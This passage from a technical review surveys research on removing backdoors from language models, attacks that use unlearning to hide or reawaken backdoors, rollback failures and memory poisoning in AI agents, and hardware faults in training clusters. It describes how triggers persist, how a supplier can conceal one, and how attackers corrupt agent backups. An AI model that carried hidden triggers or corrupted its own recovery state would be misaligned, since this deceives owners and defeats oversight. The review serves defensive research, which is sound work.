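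An owner could use this method to test an unlearning procedure before an incident, by adding noise to some training data and then trying to remove its influence. The method would not show whether a real attacker's poison had been removed, because it can detect only noise the owner has recorded.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures and tested both on simpler linear models. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than the same number of random clean examples would, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the updates that clean data produce, so further training on clean data does little to reverse it. If this also holds for large language models, it would help explain why backdoors can survive so much ordinary fine-tuning.

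Results vary with the attack in other experiments too. *MUBox* (2025) also tested ResNet-18 with the poisoned images already identified. One unlearning method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000.

Even a fall in the attack success rate to zero can mislead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, describe how gradient ascent can redirect a trigger instead of disabling it. Suppose a backdoored news classifier labels every article containing the trigger as sport. A classifier gives each category *k* a score *z*, which it converts into a probability *p*. When gradient ascent increases the error on the attacker's label *y\**, the scores change in proportion to

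$$\Delta z_{y^*} \propto p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \Delta z_k \propto p_k \quad (k \neq y^*)$$

The score for sport falls and the scores for all other categories rise, with the largest increase going to the category that was already the most likely alternative, whether or not it is correct. The repaired model may therefore label every triggered article as business news, and a tester who counts only "sport" answers would report complete success. It is better to measure how often the model classifies triggered articles correctly.

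Chapagain and colleagues instead propose pairing each clean text with a copy containing the trigger and training the model to treat the two alike. They tested this method on models with 66 million to about 7 billion parameters that classified film reviews, hate speech and news topics. Models repaired this way classified triggered texts more accurately than models repaired with the other methods tested, with limited loss of accuracy on clean texts. The method needs a known or reconstructed trigger, and they say it offers no formal guarantee against other triggers.

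### Cutting a known trigger out of the weights

A repair can also damage a model's safeguards. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) study this problem in language models in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. They assume the defender has the weights and knows the trigger, but has neither a clean copy of the model nor the poisoned data.

Their method, NEEDLE, edits the model's weights without further training. As a language model processes text, each layer adds a list of numbers to a running internal state. Kim and colleagues compare this state when the model responds to prompts with and without the trigger. The average difference gives a direction *b* that largely captures the backdoor. Simply stopping the layers from adding to the state along *b* removed the backdoor in their tests, but also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because *b* overlaps with the directions the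 model uses when it refuses.

They therefore identify four directions associated with refusal and collect them in a matrix *R*. If *W* is the matrix that determines what a layer writes, the edited version is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

Here *u* is the part of *b* orthogonal to the refusal directions. The product *b*ᵀ*u* equals ‖*u*‖², so the edited layer writes nothing along *b*. Since *R*ᵀ*u* is zero, the edit doesn't change what the layer writes along the refusal directions. Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so the method edits the layers from lowest to highest and corrects any drift in refusal as it goes.

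NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences compared, across several model families and types of attack. For backdoors that insert malicious code, the rate fell to 0%. NEEDLE also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts less than the other defences did, and had minimal effect on capability and safety. The formula fails if *b* lies entirely within the refusal directions, because *u* is then zero. A backdoor designed to switch off refusals might come close to meeting this condition.

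These results apply only to the backdoor whose trigger the defender knows. If the attacker planted a second backdoor, the test would not reveal it. Kim and colleagues expect defenders to obtain triggers from separate detection methods, some of which try to recover a trigger from a backdoored model. An owner could repeat such a search after the repair to look for triggers the first one missed. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that no backdoor remains, because a search can fail and some backdoors are provably undetectable.

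### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Several research groups reported in 2026 that removing one backdoor can weaken others. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor of their own, remove it, and hope that the attacker's disappears with it.

Bouger and colleagues give the most detailed account of when this works. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, which made it switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write entirely in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and tested each of the others on 1,000 passages.

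In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds, with an average success rate near 100%. The effect also extends to backdoors planted earlier in training. Gaperon's developers had deliberately included the French and German backdoors in its original training data, and removing either one also removed the other. Scores on standard tests of general ability did not fall substantially.

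To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how each removal changed the activity inside the model. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it changed this activity in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. The closer the match, the lower the remaining attack success rate, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. An owner can't use this measure to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires removing that backdoor directly, with its trigger.

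All eight triggers were strings of three rare words, so the models may have learned only to ignore strings of that form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an attacker could design a backdoor that works differently enough inside the model to survive the repair.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested more varied forms of trigger: a random string of letters, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Each trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The defender knew the attacker's aim but not the trigger. The researchers used 200 examples to teach each model a dummy trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic", and then another 200 to teach it to refuse when the word appeared. The main tests used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

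Iwahana and colleagues report that the unknown backdoors became substantially less effective, while the models' helpfulness scores held up. One likely reason is that different triggers had similar effects inside the models. On a scale where 1 means two triggers push a layer's activity in the same direction, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and triggers of different types scored 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because the triggers produce similar answers.

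The removal test used only 99 harmful prompts. Even if a repaired model had refused all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 3%. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for keywords, a method that can count an answer as a refusal when it begins with an apology and then complies. The three kinds of attack date from 2017 and 2021, long before this defence, so success against them is little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows that defenders use dummy backdoors.

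Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) claim in *BackFlush* that their repair requires no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. They train the suspect model on extra examples and then make it unlearn them, which also disrupts the older backdoor. They report an attack success rate of about 1% after the repair, with about 99% accuracy on clean inputs. Their first version used gradient ascent, which removed backdoors but also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that lets its owner prove where it came from. They replaced gradient ascent with a gentler method that preserves the watermark. A watermark of this kind is itself a secret trigger with a fixed response, so a repair that removes every link between a secret trigger and a fixed response would remove the watermark too.

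The BackFlush result is hard to reconcile with the fixed-sentence backdoors that survived in the experiments by Bouger and colleagues, because several of Rachapudi and colleagues' example backdoors also produce short fixed statements. The two groups removed their own planted material in different ways, which might explain the difference, but confirming this would require testing both methods on the same models.

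BackFlush also includes a detector, which an owner could use to check a model after a repair. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily than a clean model does. The detector starts training the suspect model and a clean one on the same made-up triggers and compares their initial errors, so an owner needs a clean model to run it. A repaired model might also cause a false alarm, because the repair has just taught it associations and then removed them. Before relying on the detector, an owner would need to test it on models that had gone through the same repair but had never had a backdoor.

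### When the repair helps the attacker

Unlearning can also hide a backdoor. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) imagine a supplier who promises to remove certain knowledge from a language model but secretly arranges for it to return when a trigger appears. They demonstrated this on a 7-billion-parameter model that was supposed to forget the contents of some books, and repeated it with a second unlearning method and a second set of forbidden knowledge. The model gave the forgotten answers when the trigger was present, but otherwise passed the usual tests of forgetting and remained as useful as a genuinely unlearned model.

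An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would approve this model. The attack requires control over the unlearning process, so owners can avoid it by doing the unlearning themselves on a model they trust, but a buyer who receives only the finished weights cannot. Even honest unlearning doesn't always remove the knowledge. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten material through cleverly worded prompts or a little further training.

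Other attacks come from an outsider rather than a dishonest supplier. The outsider contributes training data to a model and later asks for some of it to be deleted, as privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may allow. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an image classifier can contain a backdoor that stays dormant as long as certain other training examples suppress it. The backdoor becomes active once the owner makes the model unlearn those examples. Every example has a correct label, and the attacker asks to delete only data that they submitted.

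In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) achieve a similar effect by having the owner unlearn unaltered images, which strengthens a weak signal hidden elsewhere in the training data. They argue that screening deletion requests cannot fully prevent this, since the images in the requests are genuine. Both studies used small, standard image datasets, and neither shows that the attack works on a large language model.

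Even perfect unlearning may not protect against the attack that Zhao and colleagues describe. If the owner deletes the examples that keep a backdoor dormant and retrains from scratch, the new model still learns the backdoor from the poison, and nothing suppresses it. Tests run before the deletion would not reveal the backdoor, because it was inactive then. The owner would have to test the model again after every deletion, without knowing the trigger. Going back to the earlier model would make the backdoor dormant again, but it would also restore the influence of data that the owner may be legally required to remove.

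## Experiments on restoring AI agents to an earlier state

An AI agent can go wrong because of damage to its notes, its files or a half-finished task, even when its model's weights are sound. The obvious remedy is to return the agent to a checkpoint from before the trouble began. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, list permissions, credentials, unfinished commitments and the conditions that trigger later actions, as well as memories, among the things agents carry from one session to the next. They call rollback the rarest capability in the research they surveyed.

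### What a checkpoint covers

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and tested five of them. Some save only *framework state*, which means the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps that the agent's software tracks. Coding agents often save the *workspace*, mainly the project files. The broadest checkpoints take more time and storage because they copy a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its files, memory and running programs.

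| System | What a checkpoint saves | When the system saves one | What restoring does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps | Resumes there and runs the later steps again |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | By default, after each completed task | Resumes without repeating completed tasks |
| Hermes | Project files | Before changing files or running a destructive command | Restores the files and removes the latest turn of the conversation |
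| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and commands | Restores the files, the history or both |
| E2B | A virtual machine's files, memory and running programs | When the developer asks | Starts a new copy of the machine |

Checkpoints can have gaps even in what they are meant to cover. By default, Hermes skips any file larger than 10 MB. It also keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project, so the one an owner needs after a long task may be gone.

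None of these systems can restore the outside world. Even restoring a whole virtual machine from a copy leaves the agent's sent emails in other people's inboxes. The bank, the mail server and the customer database belong to other people, who have no reason to roll them back because an agent crashed. These services also keep changing for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### One valid history

Wu and colleagues model an agent as several parts, such as the conversation, the files and a running tool, each of which passes through its own sequence of states. Let $s_i$ be the state of part $i$ that the checkpoint saved, and let $K$ be the set of parts it covers. A rollback at time $t$ then produces the combination

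$$\hat{X} = \big(\,(s_i)_{i \in K},\ (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\ W^{t}\,\big)$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the state of a part that the checkpoint left out. That part may have kept running, restarted from scratch or been restored from another copy. $W^t$ is the outside world at the moment of rollback. The restored agent therefore combines states from different times, even when $K$ includes every part of the agent, because $W^t$ is still current.

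Wu and colleagues propose a requirement called *execution continuity*. The states, decisions and effects that survive a rollback must all fit one valid history, meaning a run that could have happened without any rollback. A rollback can break this requirement by producing an impossible combination, such as a passed security scan alongside unscanned files. It can also permit a next step that no uninterrupted run would allow, such as using a one-time approval twice.

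They identify five ways this happens. *Incomplete state* means the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent checks a deployment file and records that it is valid. After a crash, the framework restores the record, but the file, which was outside the checkpoint, reverts to its original, unchecked form. *Inconsistent state* means the checkpoint includes what the agent needs, but saved at different moments. For example, the conversation may have been saved after a test and the code before the fix, so the agent submits the faulty code as tested.

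An *external state mismatch* occurs when the restored agent relies on information that is no longer true. For example, its list of employees who should receive confidential documents may include someone who has since left.

In *divergent replay*, the agent repeats a step and gets a different result, because language models choose their words partly at random and outside services may return different responses. This can give faulty work several chances to pass a check. When a random selection of tests catches a certain defect 70% of the time, a program with that defect has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt. If a rollback erases each failed result, the program's chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

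In the last type, an *unrecorded external effect*, the agent does something after the checkpoint that rollback cannot undo, and the rollback erases the agent's record of it. For example, an agent that obtained an access key from a cloud service after the checkpoint may request another after the rollback and manage only the second, leaving the first active and untracked.

These failures can occur even when the checkpoint is intact and the recovery software works correctly. Wu and colleagues demonstrated three with serious consequences. Hermes released infected code based on a scan of the cleaned version, Cline applied a mail-forwarding rule to a real mailbox when the user had authorised it only for a test mailbox, and a LangGraph agent paid an invoice twice.

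### How often rollback broke the history

To measure how common the failures are, Wu and colleagues used 347 traces, or records of agents working through benchmark tasks. TerminalBench, in which agents work at a command line, supplied 241, and AgentBench, which includes databases and a simulated household, supplied 106. The researchers ran each task in all five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own mechanism, reran the relevant later steps where necessary and looked for the five failures. A single execution could have more than one failure.

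| Framework | Incomplete state | Inconsistent state | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B had no incomplete or inconsistent state because it copies files and memory together. Hermes and Cline can restore files and conversation to different moments, which explains their high rates of inconsistency. The frameworks save checkpoints at different times, so the table is not a safety ranking. CrewAI, for example, had no external mismatches because its checkpoints dated from the start of the task, before the agent depended on anything external.

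The 2.3% figure for unrecorded effects reflects the choice of tasks. Most of them involve local files, local databases or simulated environments, and few make a lasting change through an outside service. The figure therefore includes many executions that sent no payment or message and so could not lose the record of one. Estimating the risk for an agent that handles invoices all day would require counting failures only among executions that made a lasting outside change.

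The high figures also need careful reading, because Wu and colleagues defined a security-relevant change broadly, as any change that could make the task fail or alter its outcome. A divergent replay in 67.7% of executions therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks did harm. However, the researchers selected 30 of the failures and turned all of them into working attacks, assuming the user had installed a malicious set of instructions. If those 30 were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of failures that could not be turned into such an attack is about 10%. They also checked their automated detection by hand and found that it was right in 98.7% of the cases it reported.

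Some of the causes are easy to fix. The saved states contained 1,357 vague references to outside circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. After a rollback, "now" refers to a different time. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the actual time, version or account instead, and recording the procedure in enough detail that a replay follows it closely. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's conversation and environment together, which should prevent the mismatch seen in Hermes and Cline. The system also lets the agent remember its abandoned attempts after a rollback.

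### Paying an invoice twice

Suppose an agent has approval to pay an invoice for £4,000. At 10:00, its framework saves a checkpoint that records the payment as approved but not yet made. At 10:01, the agent sends the payment and the bank completes it. The agent then asks another service for the receipt, the request fails, and the step stops before the framework can save its result. Recovery restores the agent to the 10:00 checkpoint, where the invoice still appears unpaid, so the agent pays the £4,000 again.

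A *stable transaction identifier* prevents the duplicate payment. Before the 10:00 checkpoint, the software creates an identifier for the payment, such as INV-1047-PAY, and saves it with the rest of the state. The agent sends the identifier with the payment request, and the bank stores it with the transaction. After the rollback, the agent sends its second request with the same identifier. The bank finds the completed payment under that identifier and returns the original result instead of paying again. Engineers call an operation *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect.

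The identifier must stay the same after the rollback. If the agent generated a new one for each attempt, the bank would treat the attempts as two unrelated payments. Letting the language model write the identifier would be unwise, because a replay might produce a different string. The bank must also support such identifiers and still have this one on file when the repeat request arrives.

Recording the payment as complete before sending it doesn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps leaves an unpaid invoice marked as paid. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows involving payments, messages or changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows, and recording first went wrong in 93. These results show that neither order is safe, but they don't predict how often a working system would fail,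 because every failure was timed for the worst possible moment.

Other designs try to manage outside effects after a rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several from 2026. ACRFence records irreversible effects and requires the agent either to replay them as recorded or to treat what follows as a separate branch. Planarian stores a *compensating action* for each remote change, such as a refund for a payment, and carries it out during rollback. The comparison finds that all of these systems still need to reconcile the agent's records with effects that have already reached outside services. A compensating action may also expire. *MemTX* (2026) describes a repair system that labels each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, and acknowledges that these fixed labels cannot represent a refund that is reversible only until it settles.

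### Backups beyond the agent's reach

Restoring an agent to an earlier state requires an intact checkpoint, but an attacker may have corrupted it. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files. An agent has to write to some of these files to do its job. An attacker who controls the agent's decisions can therefore use its legitimate permissions to corrupt them, along with any backups stored under the agent's own user account.

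The researchers compared backups under the agent's account with backups under a separate, protected account. Both kinds restored the files after ordinary corruption. When the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach, only the protected copy survived, so restoration from the agent's account failed. In a further test using only protected backups, the researchers recovered from all eight attacks that they tried. The restored files matched the originals byte for byte and passed a separate check that they worked.

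Eight successes alone are weak evidence, because the failure rate could still be as high as about 31% (the 95% upper bound). A better reason to trust the result is that the agent's account had no permission to alter the protected copies. However, an attacker who controlled the operating system could bypass that restriction, and the study assumed that the operating system was secure.

Restoring also discarded legitimate work. The researchers made one genuine update after each backup in the comparison, and every successful restoration erased it. To see how much an owner might lose in practice, they counted the files changed in 236 sessions without an attack. The median session changed one of the agent's memory, instruction or settings files. Coding sessions changed 0.15 of these files on average, and system-administration sessions changed 2.09. These figures cover going back one session and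 can't be multiplied to estimate the loss from an older backup, because several sessions may change the same file.

The researchers also knew which backup was clean. A real owner would first have to work out when the corruption occurred, and automatic alarms are of limited help with that. A file-integrity checker caught 52 of 55 attacks but raised an alarm in 32 of 60 normal sessions, including every session in which the agent legitimately updated its own files. The most selective detectors raised only 3 false alarms in those normal sessions, but they could assess only 23 of the attacks, and the better one caught 15. The three preventive controls that blocked all six tested ways of altering a memory file also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

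### Tracing what a bad memory produced

An owner who knows which memory is bad may prefer to delete only that memory, but this is rarely enough. Suppose a purchasing agent reads a forged email about a supplier's new bank details and saves a note of it. A week later, the agent writes a summary of the supplier and then a procedure for paying its invoices, both of which include the new account number. If the owner deletes only the note, the agent will still pay the forger when it follows the procedure.

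Recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, while recovery has to deal with every relevant place where the bad influence could become active again. A test that ends when the agent gives one correct answer can't show that all of these places have been dealt with.

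Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the effect of leaving conclusions in an AI agent's memory after correcting the facts behind them. Their simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions based on the facts. The researchers corrected each wrong fact twenty steps after it arrived. The assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when they corrected the fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion.

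The safest repair is to recompute everything that descends from the bad fact, but only about a quarter of the descendants in this experiment were wrong. Suppose the assistant concludes that an order will be late if at least two of four problems have occurred, and three have. Correcting any one of the three leaves the conclusion true, because two problems remain. A system that records only the inputs whose removal would change the answer would therefore record none of them. If the owner later corrects a second, the conclusion becomes false, and no record connects it to either correction.

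Chae and colleagues show that it is enough to record a *certificate*, a set of inputs that settles the conclusion on its own. In symbols, if $f$ is the rule and $x$ the inputs, a set $S$ is a certificate when

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S$$

In this example, any two of the three problems form a certificate. As long as neither changes, the conclusion holds regardless of the other inputs. If either changes, the system recomputes the conclusion from all four inputs and records a new certificate. The researchers prove that this procedure keeps every stored conclusion consistent with the current facts through any sequence of corrections, provided the rules and dependencies stay fixed and the system computes each conclusion correctly.

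A language model that noted which memories supported each conclusion nearly always recorded a certificate. In the longest chains of reasoning, its notes covered only half of the true dependencies, but following them found 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair. Following random records with the same number of links found about two-thirds. The saving depends on redundant support, and almost nothing could be left out on a public test in which every link in the chain was essential. The planted facts were also plain errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would keep equally good notes on text an attacker had written to mislead it.

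Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested repair on agents that also use tools. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with a memory that was poisoned, out of date, taken from the wrong user or garbled in a summary. They identified the faulty memories for the repair methods, so the test did not cover finding them. Their own method follows recorded links from the faulty memory to later claims, plans and actions, keeps anything that has independent support, and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer.

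The researchers then repeated the question with the repaired memory to see whether the fault came back. The last column below shows the product of the two results, which is the share of all cases that were right after the repair and still right on the second run.

| Repair | Right after repair | Wrong again on second run | Right both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
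| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Selective tracing was the best method for correcting the immediate answer, but its repairs lasted less often than those based on the language model's judgement. Rerunning nearly everything produced lasting repairs much more often than either, but took about four times the resources. Clearing the memory did badly because it also destroyed all the sound memories. The faults that returned were most often outdated memories. Selective tracing's repairs of outdated memories failed on the second run in 78.1% of cases.

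The experiment hardly tested the removal of derived memories, though. The method spares a memory if it finds independent support for any part of its content. Of the 143 derived memories it considered, it kept 141 on those grounds and quarantined none. Chae and colleagues criticise this rule because one surviving input doesn't justify a conclusion that needs several. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a stricter approach that immediately withdraws every descendant of a bad memory and puts replacements into service only after validating them. The agent has less to work with during the repair, but it can't act on a contaminated summary.

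All of these methods need a record of what was derived from what. *MemTX* states that its repair covers only recorded links, so any derivation the agent did not record goes unrepaired. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) asks developers to preserve the links between evidence, tools, memory, state changes and actions while the agent runs, because they are difficult to reconstruct later from a conversation log.

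Searching for suspicious content is a poor substitute. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test called PurgeBench, which plants 30 bad entries in an agent's memory, applies a repair and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{harmonic mean}(E, U) \times R$$

where *E* measures how much of the poison is gone, *U* how much useful memory remains, and *R* how well the store resists its return. Doing nothing scores zero because *E* is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because *U* is. A set of detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036. They search for hidden commands and leaked secrets, and a plausible false statement contains neither. Records of each entry's origin were the most effective aid to recovery in the test. The team behind *memorywire*, a format that stores such records, also designed PurgeBench, so an independent test would be useful.

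### Repairing harm that rollback cannot undo

After an agent leaks a file or installs malicious software, someone has to act to limit the damage. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied whether the agent could do this itself. In one scenario, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's public chat channel. It then deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the correct private channel and explains the mistake to the people affected.

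The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew eight criteria from the answers: thoroughness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, prevention of a repeat, avoidance of new harm, communication, and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then used these criteria to compare 1,130 pairs of plans. Overall, people favoured quick and narrowly targeted plans, even if they were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat in the long term. Their priorities varied with the setting. For example, they gave more weight to communication and user choice in scenarios about mental health support, and to speed in traffic routing.

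Li and colleagues used these judgements to help an agent choose a recovery plan. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. In one version, another language model applied the eight criteria to pick the best of ten candidate plans for the agent. In the other, a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons picked the plan. The researchers tested both versions on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop where some harm has already occurred. The agent was limited to either 15 or 50 steps. Human judges compared complete recovery attempts in pairs.

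The results use a scale like chess ratings, on which a lead of $\Delta$ points means that judges prefer an agent's attempt with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

The version with the trained model scored 120 points above the unaided agent, so judges would prefer its attempt about 67% of the time. The version with the written criteria scored 75 points above the unaided agent, so judges would prefer its attempt about 61% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant, and the advantage was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps.

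These scores measure preference, so an attempt can win a comparison without making the system safe, for example when both agents leave malicious software running. The preference for quick, narrow fixes is a particular concern after a break-in, because stopping the visible program may leave the intruder's other changes in place. The judges of the original plans also often disagreed. On 130 pairs that two people rated, their agreement scored 0.15 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans in a pair were equally likely to win, that would mean agreeing about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in what people value and suggest that future agents should adapt to the individual user.

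The agents also didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, because each task began with a description of the harm they had caused. An agent with a poisoned memory might regard the harmful state as correct, and the experiment didn't test whether such an agent would start a recovery.

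## Hardware faults and lost connections in training clusters, vehicles and edge devices

A large training run may restart from a checkpoint several times a day. Thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, exchange results at every step, so a failure in one usually stops them all. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024 and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 3.1 hours.

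### Surviving a failure every few hours

After each failure, engineers or their software have to notice that training has stopped, find and remove the faulty machine, bring in a replacement, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but saving them takes time too. Let *C* be the time training pauses for each save, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys *T*/2 of work once every *M*. The share of time lost is therefore roughly

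$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } T = \sqrt{2CM}$$

This approximation works when failures arrive at random and each save takes much less time than the usual gap between failures. For Llama 3, *M* was about 186 minutes. If each save took one minute, the best interval would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work would then each take up about 5% of the time. The exact interval matters little, since saving every 30 minutes would raise the total time lost only from about 10% to 11%.

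Restarting also takes time, however often the engineers save. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it often took more than 10 minutes on about 10,000 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, that would take up another 5% of training time. Larger clusters lose more time. If 100,000 GPUs each failed as often as Meta's did, the run would stop about every 30 minutes. If each save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be just under 8 minutes, and about 26% of training time would be lost before counting restarts.

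ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reduced both the time spent saving and the work lost after a failure with a system called ByteRobust. While training continues, ByteRobust copies each machine's model state into that machine's memory and the memory of a second machine, so each save pauses training for at most 0.04 seconds. Because the software may remove a whole group of machines at once, it places the second copy outside the first machine's group. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, saving after every step slowed training by less than 1%.

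The software often removes whole groups of machines. When a run hangs without an error message, ByteRobust compares what the programs on all the machines are doing and removes the group containing the outliers. In a run on 9,600 GPUs, this could remove eight machines when only one or two were faulty. This is acceptable because idle GPUs cost more than a few wrongly removed machines. Wan and colleagues keep enough tested spares ready to cover 99% of expected cases, which is four for a cluster of 1,024 machines. Their calculation assumes that machines fail independently. If a failed network switch disconnected 32 machines at once (a common-cause failure), the other 28 replacements would have to be set up from scratch.

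In two production runs on 9,600 GPUs, lasting three months and one month, up to 97% of the time went into productive training. Most repairs were simple. Across 19 large runs, 33% of failures were fixed by removing a machine that routine monitoring had flagged, 23% by restarting without any change, and 9% by undoing a recent code change. The hard cases were those without a clear error message, which made up about 11% of incidents across all of ByteDance's training jobs over three months. Some machines slow down without failing, and the others have to wait for them. *GUARD* describes a system that looks for such machines during training and tests them offline, because standard health checks often miss them.

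### Chips that compute wrongly

The 97% figure measures time, so arithmetic errors would not lower it. *Silent data corruption* occurs when a chip produces an incorrect result without an error signal. The result then spreads to the other machines as they combine their updates to the model.

Measured rates of silent data corruption are low for each chip but high enough to affect every large training run. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six of its Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. In the most detailed count, from ByteDance, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, as reported in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. That is about one incident every eight days for a cluster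 of 10,000 GPUs.

Meta's six interruptions were about half ByteDance's rate per GPU-hour. One possible reason is that Meta counted only corruption that stopped the run, whereas most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found set off no alarm in the training software. Lei and colleagues may also have undercounted, because their detector checks only selected calculations.

Ma and colleagues used 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for computing incorrectly to test how the corruption affects a model. They trained identical models on a faulty and a healthy machine at the same time, using settings that make healthy machines produce bit-identical results. In training from scratch, the *loss*, the usual measure of prediction error, looked the same on both machines while the weights drifted apart. When they fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty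 machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one. But in one case, the loss jumped near the end of training and accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

A normal loss is therefore weak evidence that a run is sound. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *TrainSDC*, where they flipped bits at chosen points in two small language models. Many faults caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to caused only a modest jump but left the largest error at the end of training, so an alarm set to detect jumps would tend to miss the faults that did the most lasting damage.

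These experiments used small models or single machines, so they may understate the risk to large training runs. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is, and that invalid values appeared when larger models were trained on faulty hardware.

### Finding the faulty chip

A faulty chip is hard to find because it usually works. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes how ByteDance engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two, then jumped again in several later runs at different steps. A software bug would normally have made the loss jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

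Standard hardware tests miss many such chips. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests missed more than 60%, while Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught about 70%. Both figures come from the same company but probably cover different tests and chips. Testing new hardware is not enough either, because only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared before the GPU entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

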